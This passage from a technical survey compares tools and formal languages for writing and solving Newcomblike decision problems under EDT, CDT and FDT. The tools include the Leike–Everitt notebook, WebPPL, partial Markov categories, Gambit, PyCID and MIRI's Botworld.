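The split is clearest in the first row. An action-evidential agent learns nothing about the box's contents from her decision to look, so she expects a full box half the time. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on her intention to take one box whatever she sees. In the table of probabilities, agents with full boxes are 99 times as likely to act that way as agents with empty ones, so she expects to find the million.

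Her plan to look and then take one box ties for the highest policy-evidential value, and the notebook marks it "BEST", but the theory doesn't recommend it. Once she has seen a full box, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so she abandons the plan. Everitt and colleagues accept only time-consistent policies, meaning those the agent would still want to follow at every later step, and the notebook checks this in a separate calculation. Both evidential agents therefore take one box without looking. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether she looks.

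Both evidential theories recommend against looking, but they differ on how much worse it would be. Each agent knows that she would take both boxes after looking. The action-evidential agent assigns looking a value of $501,000 and would pay up to $489,000 to avoid it, while the policy-evidential agent assigns it a value of $11,000 and would pay up to $979,000.

In Newcomb with precommitment, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse, because they intend to take one box anyway and expect $990,000. The causal agent signs and takes one box, which she values at $700,000, compared with $501,000 for refusing and taking both.

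The $700,000 depends on some rows of the table that Leike and Everitt filled in by hand. In those rows, an agent who has signed finds the million even if the hidden state is "empty". They reason that a causal agent under contract will take one box and the predictor will foresee this, so the box will be full. This is plausible if she signs before the prediction, but the program doesn't derive it. If she signed after the predictor had left, the original contents would stay in place. Signing and taking one box would then be worth half a million minus the fee, or $200,000, and she would refuse to sign.

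### A verdict that depends on a filler act

The two evidential theories recommend different choices in only one example, sequential toxoplasmosis. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If she doesn't go and is infected, she falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. If she doesn't go and isn't infected, she always meets the kitten. The probabilities of petting it and the other utilities are the same as before.

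| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay away, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.40 |
| Stay away, leave the kitten alone | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |

Only the policy-evidential agent stays away from the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that she knows she would leave a kitten alone, takes this as evidence that she is healthy, and so sees less need for treatment.

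The arithmetic suggests a different cause. The notebook requires every history to contain two acts, so an agent who falls ill before meeting a kitten must still perform an "empty" act. There are two empty acts, each with probability one half, and the policy names one of them. Half of the agents who fall ill before meeting a kitten therefore don't count as following the policy, which makes its followers look healthier than they are. The paper's hand calculation contains the same factor of one half.

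Suppose instead that an agent who has fallen ill has no further choices to make. Then 84% of infected agents who skip the doctor behave as the policy requires, most of them because they never meet a kitten. Among healthy agents the figure is 80%. Following the policy is now very slight evidence of having the parasite. Its policy-evidential value drops from −3.55 to about −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor as well. If the doctor charged 4.5 instead of 4, the disagreement between the two theories would be reversed, with the action-evidential agent staying away and the policy-evidential agent seeing the doctor.

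The two theories can still be told apart, since they give different values in both versions. But the published verdict depends on a number that corresponds to nothing in the story. Anyone can discover this by changing one entry and rerunning the notebook, which is a good reason to publish such code.

Everitt and colleagues point out another choice the modeller must make. The modeller can rewrite Newcomb's problem with a single, trivial hidden state, so that chance determines the payoff after the agent has acted. One-boxers still receive the million 99% of the time and two-boxers 1% of the time, so the EDT values don't change. But the CDT values become $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the causal agent takes one box.

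A causal theorist would call the rewritten table wrong because the predictor filled the box before the agent acted. That is the order of events in the story, but no record of acts and payoffs could show it. Everitt and colleagues say that a general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state is still an open question. They also acknowledge that their graphs can't represent every connection between choices. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against her own source code, the two choices match for logical reasons, but the arrows in the graphs represent only physical causes.

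### A small language for dilemmas

The LessWrong post *Implementing Decision Theory* presents a more general tool. The user writes down a dilemma in a custom format based on XML, a standard notation for structured data. A Python simulator then runs the dilemma and calls on CDT, EDT or a theory labelled "UDT" whenever someone has to choose.

The format covers nine dilemmas. Four are already familiar: both versions of Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he foresees that she will pay him once they reach town. In Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city he has predicted the agent will choose. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for money if a coin lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays her a large sum, but only if she is someone who would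 pay when asked. In Cosmic Ray, a stray particle can make the agent do something other than what she decided. The last is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about memory loss that the author found easier to write as a tree than as a network.

Each dilemma is a tree of possible events, with branches labelled "probability 50%" or "Alice chooses 'defect'", for example. The tree makes the order of events explicit, but it may have to repeat the same event. Two coin tosses take three nodes, because the second toss appears once after heads and once after tails. A Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with a probability table for each, needs only two nodes. The author suspected that a user could convert a tree into a network by marking which nodes are equivalent, but had not worked out how.

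The program logs every step of each theory's reasoning. For Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, the log runs to about 100 lines per theory, which the author found verbose but not superfluous. What the agent should do depends on what is in the box, which depends on what the predictor expected, which depends on what the agent does. The author came to see decision theory as a search for fixed points, which are answers that remain correct when put back into the calculation that produced them. Writing the code also made it obvious that CDT and EDT need a prior probability for the agent's own acts, which the author had read about but not fully absorbed.

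The author had expected every new dilemma to require an extension to the format, but found that "the dilemma language is very small". A few constructs seem to cover most of the famous cases, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a common notation. The language may be small partly because philosophers build these cases by recombining the same few devices to set the same few theories against one another. The author could imagine a critic saying that the interesting questions lie outside the language.

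Two of the nine dilemmas remained unsatisfactory. For the smoking lesion and Cosmic Ray, the author wanted a description of the problem, together with EDT code that reads it and "uses it to do poorly". The author therefore knew the right output before the description existed. A description that made the EDT agent smoke would have counted as a bad description of the smoking lesion, although defenders of the tickle defence would have welcomed it. Testing a solver this way can confirm that its code reproduces the textbook verdicts, but it provides no independent evidence for them.

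### Why its "UDT" defects against a copy

The theory labelled "UDT" tells an agent to act as she would have committed in advance to act. The author expected it to match the real UDT and FDT whenever there is only one agent. But in the prisoner's dilemma, players who follow it defect, even if both follow it and know that they do.

In the XML version, Alice chooses first, and Bob then chooses without seeing what she did. The program computes what would happen if Alice had committed to cooperating. Bob would know about her commitment and would do best by defecting. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, he would get 20 instead of 10, and Alice would get −20. If she had committed to defecting, Bob would still defect, and she would get −5. She therefore defects, and the same reasoning leads Bob to defect.

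The program search reached the opposite answer because `twin_dilemma` calls a single policy for both players, so any change to Alice's choice also changes Bob's. The XML tree has one branching point for Alice and another for Bob. The program treats both as resolved by the same theory, but when it evaluates a different choice by Alice, it has Bob respond to that choice instead of making the same one. A leader reasons this way about a follower who will learn of her commitment. The method is unsuitable for a twin, though it suits a predictor, which responds to the agent.

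The author didn't want a special rule for symmetric dilemmas, because it would be brittle, and suggested two alternatives. In one, the agent selects acts for all the players together, using game theory to find a combination that satisfies everyone. If "satisfies" means that no player could gain by changing her own act alone, the only such combination is for both to defect, so this doesn't help. In the other, the agent selects a rule that sets her act according to what the other player would do. Two players who both follow the rule "do what the other does" could consistently both cooperate or both defect, so the program would need a further basis for selecting cooperation.

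### Two shorter programs

Other forum contributors had already written FDT, CDT and EDT in the functional programming language Haskell. Their program has little documentation, but it appears to describe dilemmas as Bayesian networks. The creator of the XML format found no test case in it where an agent does something other than what her decision theory recommends. Allowing for that difference is one way to preserve the correlation in the smoking lesion problem, with one event for the theory's recommendation and another, influenced by the lesion, for the agent's act. It also remained unclear whether the program could express Sleeping Beauty.

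Another contributor wrote the core of CDT, EDT and a version of FDT in about 45 lines of Python. The program lists every possible world with its probability and utility, averages the utility for each value of one chosen variable, and returns the value with the highest average. The theories take so few lines because most of the logic is in the supporting code and the user's description of the problem.

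The Python version couldn't represent observations, so it couldn't express Parfit's hitchhiker, where the traveller knows she has reached town when she decides whether to pay. It also couldn't express XOR blackmail, where a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money only if either her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The Python version's creator asked how to add UDT, but that request has no clear meaning without observations, because choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

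The tools therefore have different limitations. The notebook allows observations and several steps but has no logical connections. The XML format can represent many kinds of events but can't make two players share a choice. The short Python program includes a version of FDT but no observations. To compare all the theories on all the standard problems, a user would have to switch between programs and rewrite the problem each time.

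### Whether a single description can serve every theory

In Altair's 2013 scheme, every decision algorithm receives the same causal network and applies the same expected utility formula. The algorithms differ only in how they modify the network first. EDT leaves the network unchanged, and CDT cuts the arrows into the agent's act. Timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, adds a node for the output of the agent's own computation, draws arrows from it to every place where that computation runs, and then intervenes on the new node.

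To draw those arrows, the TDT algorithm needs information about where the computation runs, which an ordinary network doesn't contain. Altair illustrates this with two distant calculating devices that multiply the same two numbers, much like Yudkowsky and Soares's calculators. Even if the network records the exact physical state of both devices, their outputs are independent in it. Adding a node for the mathematical product fixes this, but somebody has to recognise that both devices compute it.

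A respondent in *what is a decision theory as a mathematical object* considers defining a decision theory as a function that takes in a situation and an act and returns the probabilities of the results. The difficulty is that EDT needs only a probability distribution, while CDT needs a causal model and FDT needs a model of logical dependence. A common definition works only if some kind of structure is rich enough for all three.

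The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues come closest to such a structure. They give each variable a second node for the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism for the agent's act, D, is her decision rule, R. Each decision theory is a query on the graph, in which "obs" stands for what the agent has observed. "Updateful" theories take the observation as given, and "updateless" ones do not.

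| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D, obs] | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D), obs] | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(D), obs] | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| R] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(R)] | one box | one box | defect |
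| FDT | E[U \| do(R)] | one box | one box | cooperate |

For Newcomb's problem, EDT, CDT and FDT can all use the same graph, as this view requires. But FDT and updateless CDT use the same formula and give different answers in the twin case only because their graphs differ. In updateless CDT's graph, the twins' common source code influences both decision rules, and neither rule influences the other. In FDT's graph, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to her twin's. A solver given only one of these graphs would have to return the same answer for both theories, so the choice of graph would determine which theory's answer it gave.

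In an extreme case of this, a programmer in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* had developed a version of FDT for problems written in provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what can be proved. A computer can solve any problem written this way, though the approach can't deal with other agents. The programmer called the result "a bit tautological" because anyone who agrees to write a decision problem in such formulas has already accepted most of FDT, and FDT is then the only answer that works.

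Sjölander includes the agent's decision theory in the description of the problem, as a variable that can influence other parts of it. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, an arrow may run from this variable to the prediction. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a population, assuming that the agents' beliefs are accurate and that EDT agents take one box. The answer depends on how much more often the predictor would predict two-boxing if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. With payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, CDT does better on average only if that difference is below one in a thousand.

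The notebook's table has no such arrow. Half of the opaque boxes are full whether the EDT function or the CDT function reads the table. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about agents who follow CDT, nearly all of their boxes will be empty, and they will leave with $11,000 on average. The notebook prints $501,000, which is what a CDT agent expects if she starts out thinking the box is as likely to be full as empty.

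## Probabilistic programs and game-description languages as the common notation

The tools in the previous section were all custom-built, and each could express only some of the problems. Other fields already have general languages for uncertain situations. Cognitive scientists write probabilistic programs, and game theorists describe games with trees and rules. If one of these languages could express every Newcomblike problem, decision theorists wouldn't need a new notation. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) think no common language exists yet for problems of this kind, and propose one in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*.

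### Sampling and conditioning

Church is a probabilistic programming language for modelling human thought, and WebPPL is a successor built on part of JavaScript. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum build Church from very few parts, including `flip`, a function that makes a random choice. Conditioning needs no extra parts, because a program can draw a sample, check it against the evidence and start again if it doesn't fit. Practical implementations use faster methods to reach the same answer. Goodman and colleagues also state a theorem that a language like this can represent any probability distribution a computer can calculate, so in principle Church can represent every table in Leike and Everitt's notebook.

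Goodman and colleagues describe a program that compares a random number with itself. The two values are always equal if the computer draws the number first and then puts it in both places, but they sometimes differ if it puts the instruction to draw a number in both places. The language Church draws the number first, but an author can get either result by choosing where to put the draw in the program.

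A program for twins must also specify whether they share one random draw or make separate ones, since the phrase "identical twin" fits both. Suppose each twin cooperates with probability one half. If they share a draw, they always make the same choice, and with the payoffs used earlier (10 for mutual cooperation, −5 for mutual defection) each gets 2.5 on average. If they draw separately, the average is 1.25. Church's `mem` operator makes a function store its result for each input, so wrapping the twins' policy in `mem` replaces the separate draws with a shared one.

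### Choosing an act by conditioning on a good outcome

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), an online textbook at agentmodels.org, uses WebPPL to write agents. The first agent, Tom, wants pizza and must choose between an Italian restaurant, which serves it, and a French one, which doesn't. One function, `maxAgent`, solves the problem by trying each restaurant and keeping the one with the higher utility. Another, `inferenceAgent`, picks a restaurant at random, conditions on Tom's getting pizza, and returns the resulting probability of each restaurant. This second method is known as planning as inference.

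Both functions send Tom to the Italian restaurant, but they can disagree about Newcomblike problems. Here is the smoking lesion program from the start of the report, rewritten so that the agent infers her act from the good outcome:

```
Infer(function() {
  var lesion = flip(0.1)
  var smoke  = flip(lesion ? 0.9 : 0.2)
  var cancer = flip(lesion ? 0.99 : 0.01)
  condition(!cancer)
  return smoke
})
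```

The agent smokes in 27% of runs without the `condition` line and 20% with it. Conditioning on a good outcome is evidential reasoning, and it lowers the share of smokers because smoking is a sign of the lesion, even though smoking does not cause cancer in this program. If we replace the second `flip` with `flip(0.5)`, the lesion no longer influences smoking, and the probability of smoking is 50% with or without the condition.

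Tom's problem is like that last version, because nothing influences his random choice of restaurant. A hidden comment in the textbook chapter's source, just after the explanation of `inferenceAgent`, reads "address evidential vs causal decision theory?" There was no need to address this in the chapter, since the two theories give the same answer in all its examples. The book also had other aims, and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Evans worked, announced it as a guide to richer models of human planning that capture people's biases.

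To express an intervention, the author must add a way to override the act:

```
var world = function(forced) {
  var lesion = flip(0.1)
  var habit  = flip(lesion ? 0.9 : 0.2)
  var smoke  = (forced === undefined) ? habit : forced
  var cancer = flip(lesion ? 0.99 : 0.01)
  return {smoke: smoke,
          utility: 1000 * smoke + 1000000 * (1 - cancer)}
}
```

An EDT solver calls `world()` with no argument, conditions on each value of `smoke`, and averages the utility, which is higher for refraining. A CDT solver compares `world(true)` with `world(false)` and finds higher utility for smoking. Both theories now use the same description. But Church and WebPPL have no `do()` operator for interventions, so the programmer has to decide which line to override. Some later languages, such as Pyro, include one.

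Conditioning on a good outcome also differs from EDT in a way unrelated to causes. It favours acts that make the good outcome likely, which is the same as maximising expected utility only if there are just two grades of outcome. In a later example, Tom's meal can be bad (−10), good (6) or spectacular (8). The probabilities of these are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at the Italian restaurant, and 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at the French one. The expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3, so Tom should choose the French restaurant. If a programmer instead weights each run by *e* raised to the utility of the meal Tom got in that run, the rare spectacular meals receive most of the weight, and inference gives the Italian restaurant a probability of 62%.

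Evans and colleagues avoid this by computing each restaurant's expected utility in an inner inference and weighting by that number. Their agent then chooses French with 89% probability. The inner inference passes the restaurant in as an argument, as `maxAgent` does, so this agent reasons causally even though the outer program uses planning as inference. An EDT agent would instead condition on each act and average the utilities, without conditioning on the outcome.

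### A predictor as an inference inside another inference

In WebPPL, one `Infer` can contain another, so a program can represent one person reasoning about someone else's reasoning. *Social cognition*, a chapter of the web textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, uses the example of Sally at a vending machine. Button *a* gives a bagel 90% of the time and otherwise a cookie, while button *b* is broken and gives either with equal probability. An inner inference computes which button Sally would press for each goal, and an outer one infers her goal from the button she pressed. If she presses *b*, she probably wants a cookie (70%), because someone who wanted a bagel would usually have pressed *a*.

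The inner inference forecasts a choice from a model of the chooser, as a predictor would, but its forecast may not be correlated with the actual choice. Suppose the model gives the agent in Newcomb's problem a 0.99 probability of one-boxing, and the program draws the prediction and the act independently from that model. They match 98% of the time. Yet the opaque box is full 99% of the time whichever act she performs, so even an EDT solver recommends taking both boxes, with an expected payoff of $991,000 against $990,000 for taking one.

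The act is evidence about the prediction only if something about the agent is uncertain and affects both draws. Suppose she is equally likely to be a type that one-boxes 99% of the time or a type that two-boxes 99% of the time, and the program passes her type to the predictor. The two draws still match 98% of the time, but one-boxing is now worth $980,200 to an EDT agent and two-boxing $20,800. If she already knew her type, her act would not be evidence about the prediction, as in the previous case.

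The nesting can also go on forever. *Inference about inference*, a chapter in the first edition of the same textbook, describes a teacher who shows a learner one side of a die to indicate which of two dice she holds. The teacher reasons about what the learner will infer, the learner reasons about why the teacher chose that side, and the program never halts. The chapter solves this by limiting the depth. On seeing green, a learner who assumes that the teacher simply rolled the die picks die B about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for a learner who reasons about the teacher's choice. An agent and a predictor who model each other need a similar limit, and the programmer must decide what the innermost agent does without further reasoning.

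### Processes that can fail

In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) look for the smallest mathematical framework that can state and solve problems under EDT. A category is a collection of processes with rules for connecting them. In a Markov category the processes can be random, and we can draw them as boxes joined by wires. A process can pass its result to several others or discard it. Tossing a coin once and copying the result differs from tossing it twice, the same distinction `mem` makes for the twins.

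Markov categories can't express a constraint such as "these two results are equal". Partial Markov categories allow this by letting a process fail. The process continues if the results match, and branches where they differ contribute nothing. The surviving probabilities then add up to less than one. Dividing each by their total, which is called renormalisation, turns them back into an ordinary distribution.

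Di Lavore and colleagues turn these ideas into a small language with an arrow for sampling and an OBSERVE statement for constraints. Their first example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and the player has picked the middle one. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. If the car is on the right, which has probability 1/3, he must open the left door. If it is in the middle, which also has probability 1/3, he opens the left door half the time. Observing that he opened the left door therefore leaves weights of 1/3 for "right" and 1/6 for "middle". Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the player should switch.

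In the "Monty Fall" variant, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks the left door open. The program conditions only on the car not being behind that door, so the probability for each remaining door rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and switching doesn't help. Di Lavore and colleagues conclude that formalisation dispels confusion. They are right about this puzzle, because people who disagree about it all want the probability that the car is behind a given door, and they differ about what the host did. In Newcomb's problem, people can agree about everything the predictor did and still disagree about which probability to use.

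Di Lavore and Román's shorter version of the paper includes a complete program for Newcomb's problem in Haskell. In WebPPL, its core would look like this:

```
var newcomb = function(x) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var choice   = flip(0.5) ? 'one' : 'two'
    var forecast = flip(0.5) ? 'one' : 'two'
    condition(choice === forecast)
    condition(choice === x)
    return payoff(choice, forecast)
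  })
}
```

Both draws are 50/50, so each of the four combinations starts with probability 1/4. The first `condition` removes the two combinations in which the prediction is wrong. The second removes the remaining one in which the agent doesn't perform the act *x* under evaluation. Renormalising then raises the probability of the last combination from 1/4 to 1. In the paper's units, one-boxing yields 1,000 and two-boxing yields 1. The Haskell function `argmax` tries both values of *x* and returns "OneBox".

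This solver implements EDT because it rates each act by the average utility after conditioning on that act. Intervening on the act isn't enough to turn it into a CDT solver. If we delete the draw for `choice` and set `choice` to *x*, the line `condition(choice === forecast)` still forces the prediction to match, so one-boxing still has the higher value. Unlike an arrow in a causal graph, an equality constraint has no direction, so it doesn't show which variable should change to match the other. To get the causal answer, we must draw `choice`, condition on its matching `forecast`, and then compute the payoff from *x* instead of `choice`. One-boxing is then worth 500 and two-boxing 501.

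The even draw for the prediction is a placeholder that makes no difference while the predictor is perfect, but it affects his accuracy once he is fallible. Suppose we keep 99% of the runs where the prediction matches the act and 1% of the others. With an even draw, he is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. If the draw for `forecast` instead gives "one box" 90% of the time, he is right about 99.9% of one-boxers but only 92% of two-boxers.

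Di Lavore and Román also model the version with transparent boxes and report, as a surprise, that EDT still recommends taking one box. In most accounts, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, an EDT agent who sees both boxes full takes both. The answers differ because Di Lavore and Román condition on the act but not on what the agent sees, which gives the answer that MacDermott and colleagues attribute to updateless EDT. If we also condition on the agent seeing that the box is full, no run with two-boxing remains, because the predictor is perfect, so the value of two-boxing is undefined. With a fallible predictor, two-boxing is worth 1,001 and one-boxing 1,000.

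They model the smoking lesion problem with a gene linked to both cancer and the desire to smoke, and their EDT agent chooses not to smoke. They acknowledge that this problem needs careful modelling and leave interventions to later work.

Di Lavore and Román also write a program for Death in Damascus. A merchant gains 1,000 by avoiding Death and loses 1 by travelling to Aleppo. Death knows whether the merchant is the kind who flees, stays or tosses a coin, but can't foresee how the coin will land. The framework has no functions that take other functions as input, so Death can't receive the merchant's policy and run it. Instead, the program draws one of three types of merchant, and Death reads the type. EDT recommends tossing the coin. Di Lavore and Román give its expected utility as 445.5, but their stated payoffs yield (1,000 + 999 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 499.5, which doesn't change the recommendation.

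### Languages for the rules of games

Game theorists use different notations. Researchers at Stanford designed the Game Description Language (GDL) for competitions in which programs play games they have never encountered. A GDL file is a set of logical rules that specify the players, the starting position, the legal moves in each position, the effects of those moves, the conditions that end the game, and the players' scores. The original language has no chance events, and every player learns about every move.

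GDL-II, which Michael Thielscher introduced in 2010, adds two keywords. The keyword `random` names a player who picks each legal move with equal probability, and `sees` specifies what each player learns. Thielscher later proved that the language can describe any finite game tree whose players remember what they have seen and done. These are some of the rules for a version of Newcomb's problem in which chance fills the box:

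```
(role agent)
(role random)
(<= (legal random fill)  (true (step 1)))
(<= (legal random empty) (true (step 1)))
(<= (next full) (does random fill))
(<= (legal agent one) (true (step 2)))
(<= (legal agent two) (true (step 2)))
```

The symbol `<=` means "if", so the third line makes filling the box legal for `random` at step 1. The agent can't see into the box because no `sees` rule gives her access to its contents. By the competitions' conventions, scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the large prize can be at most 99 times the small one. A 99% chance requires a hundred equally likely moves, 99 of which have the same effect.

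Gala, which Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer developed in the 1990s, also describes games by their rules. It uses the rules to generate a game tree, which it passes to a solver. Gambit, a widely used package for game theory, lets the user build the tree directly. Its Python interface has functions for adding moves, setting the probabilities of chance events and assigning points in the tree to information sets. OpenSpiel, a library that DeepMind released in 2019, represents a game as a program that returns whose turn it is, the legal moves and what the current player can tell about the position. It includes many learning and search algorithms.

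### Why the predictor must be a player or a chance move

Every fork in a game tree belongs either to a player or to chance. The predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, so an author has to decide who makes that move. There are four obvious ways to do it:

| Who fills the box, and when | What the tree assumes | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before the agent chooses | The contents have a fixed probability | two boxes |
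| Chance, after the agent chooses | The probability depends on her act | one box |
| A player, before the agent chooses | The predictor wants to be right and must guess | two boxes |
| A player, after seeing what the agent chose | The predictor responds to her act | one box |

If chance moves first, the tree cannot represent the predictor's accuracy. If chance moves second, it can, but the tree then describes someone who fills the box after the agent has acted. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, as with the rewritten table that Everitt and colleagues discuss.

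Suppose instead that the predictor is a player who earns a point for a correct prediction. Gambit's standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Taking both boxes pays the agent $1,000 more whatever the prediction, so she takes both. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so she gets $1,000. The test for an equilibrium holds the prediction fixed while varying the agent's act, which is how CDT evaluates acts. Someone who computes the equilibrium therefore gets the CDT answer even if they never chose to use CDT.

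An author could also assign the predictor's move to the agent herself and put both moves in one information set, as if she chose once in the predictor's simulation and once for real without knowing which was which. She would have to choose the same way both times, so one-boxing would pay more. This encoding treats prediction as a kind of memory loss, like the absent-minded driver's, and raises questions about how many times she is choosing.

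### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for decisions and utilities. PyCID, a Python library that James Fox and colleagues released in 2021, computes optimal policies for diagrams with one agent and Nash equilibria for those with several. It can also compute probabilities given an observation or an intervention, so it can evaluate an ordinary causal graph by the EDT or CDT formula.

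The difficulty comes from the decision nodes, because an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable it comes from before she chooses. An arrow from the lesion to smoking therefore means that the agent knows whether she has the lesion, but without the arrow, smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Making smoking a chance variable restores the correlation, but PyCID then has no decision to optimise, and the user has to write her own code to compare the acts.

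Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. An arrow from the act to the prediction leads to one-boxing but represents the prediction as an effect of the act. An arrow from the prediction to the act lets the agent see the prediction. With no arrow, the predictor has no skill. The mechanised causal graphs described earlier avoid this by adding a node for the agent's decision rule, which can influence the prediction without going through the act.

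### How the languages compare

| Language | Correlation without causation | Access to the agent's policy | Imperfect recall | Copies | Built-in solution rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church and WebPPL | a common cause, or conditioning | yes, as a function | yes, by calling a policy twice | one function, several calls | none |
| Partial Markov categories | an equality constraint | only as a label | by repeating a process | a repeated process or a copied result | EDT |
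| GDL-II | between signals, not choices | no | only by splitting a player in two | separate players | none |
| Gala | between signals, not choices | no | no | separate players | equilibrium |
| Gambit | between signals, not choices | no | yes | separate players, or one information set | Nash equilibrium |
| OpenSpiel | between signals, not choices | only in its mean-field games | possible, but many algorithms assume players remember | separate players | a choice of algorithms |
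| PyCID | between chance variables | no | partly, by leaving out arrows | separate decisions | highest expected utility, or Nash equilibrium |

"Between signals, not choices" means that a chance event can give two players related information, but the tree still lets each player choose independently. OpenSpiel's mean-field games model very large populations, and their rules can depend on how the whole population behaves. This resembles the case of Neal's predictor, who makes one forecast for all of Toronto.

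Church and WebPPL come closest to a common notation, because a policy in them is an ordinary function that any part of the program can call. A user can give it to a predictor, run it for two twins, or call it twice with the same input to model someone who has forgotten the first occasion. They also leave the choice of decision theory to the user. But they check very little. Gambit requires a player to have the same moves at any two points she can't tell apart, whereas a WebPPL program can accidentally give the agent information she isn't supposed to have. For an ordinary game with hidden information and no predictor, Gambit is the safer choice.

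### Translating prose into a formal game

The effort of learning one of these notations would matter less if a language model could translate stories into it. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) describes a system that turns a prose description of a game into a Gambit tree. Giving a model some examples and asking for the tree worked badly, especially for games with hidden information. In the system, the model therefore first identifies the points that a player can't tell apart and writes code for those information sets, then writes code for the whole tree. If Gambit rejects the code, the system returns the error message to the model along with advice on common mistakes.

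They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 18 games of their own, including versions of Kuhn poker and noughts and crosses. The games varied in length, number of players, and whether players remembered their earlier moves. With the full system, the best model translated all 18 correctly. The system also scored 100% on a second collection, by Mensfelt and colleagues. That collection consists mostly of two-player games with simultaneous moves and includes many different stories for the same game. These models are now several generations old, so translating ordinary games no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

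Other researchers have used different formats. Deng and colleagues describe how Mensfelt's group translated games into logic programs and later found a computer-checkable condition that any correct translation must meet. Daskalakis and colleagues started from stories in which the characters had already made their decisions. They used a language model to add the choices the characters could have made instead, then used Gambit to predict behaviour from the equilibria.

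A score of 18 out of 18 is meaningful because each of those games has an agreed tree. Newcomb's problem has at least the four trees in the table above, and they lead to opposite recommendations. Gambit would accept any of them without an error, so the system's debugging step wouldn't detect that a model had chosen the wrong one. If a model always made the predictor a chance move before the agent's choice, its code would always be valid and the solution would always be to take both boxes. An examiner would have to specify how the predictor works before marking such a translation right or wrong.

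## The view that agents should be run in a world and judged by results

The tools described so far compute what a theory recommends, so anyone who rejects the formula or the description can reject the answer. Some programmers would rather put agents into a world, let them act and count what each one ends up with. Their motive, as Topper (2020) states it in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, is that it would be better to settle the question of the transparent boxes by experiment than by philosophical argument.

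Running the agent also changes what a problem's author has to write. A table or tree describes the problem to an agent outside it. In a simulated world, the agent is code in the same memory as everything else, so other parts of the world can read, copy or overwrite it. A predictor is then something that has examined the agent's code, and a twin is a second copy of that code, so neither has to be represented by a special arrow in a diagram.

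### Botworld

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, built such a world, *Botworld*, in 2014. It is a cellular automaton, a grid that changes in steps according to fixed rules. Each cell can hold robots and items. A robot can move to a neighbouring cell, pick up or drop items, attack or build other robots, or inspect a robot in the same cell and obtain its code.

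Each robot contains a register machine, a very simple computer whose memory is a row of numbered slots. Slot 0 holds the robot's program and slot 2 holds its next action. A robot can therefore rewrite itself with an ordinary instruction that copies into slot 0. The processor limits how many instructions the robot can carry out per step.

Every step has two phases. In the environment phase, Botworld carries out the actions the robots chose in the previous step and records what happened in each cell. In the computation phase, each robot receives the record for its own cell, runs its program and leaves its next action in slot 2.

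*Exploring Botworld*, a post that accompanied version 1.1, describes a prisoner's dilemma written for this grid. Two robots start in their own players' home squares, each holding an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. The game lasts one step, in which each robot either stays or moves to the other player's home square. If both move, each player gets $2, and if both stay, each gets $1. If only one moves, its player gets nothing and the other gets $3. The robots start in different cells, so neither can inspect the other in time, and anything a robot knows about the other has to come from the person who programmed it.

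One of Botworld's designers sketched a stranger game that would be hard to draw as a tree. A robot in the next square has a valuable item. It will carry the item to the player's home square only if a visitor has stood beside it for two turns and it has inspected the visitor's program and found it to be the shortest one that never does anything. To win, the player's robot must walk over and replace its own program with that one.

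The designer's target was AIXI, an idealised agent that searches through programs and acts as the most promising one would. AIXI would walk over and stand still, but the inspection would reveal the elaborate program by which it chose to do so, and the item would stay where it was. Few people would call this a fair problem, since the prize depends on the agent's code as well as its behaviour, but it does show that an input-output description of an agent leaves something out.

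Readers kept asking what they were supposed to do with Botworld, and *Exploring Botworld* answers that most of them needn't do anything. MIRI's researchers wanted concrete situations in which to find the weak points of different mathematical models of AI. They had no plans to make Botworld more than "an explanatory tool", and they expected to describe complex agents playing simple games.

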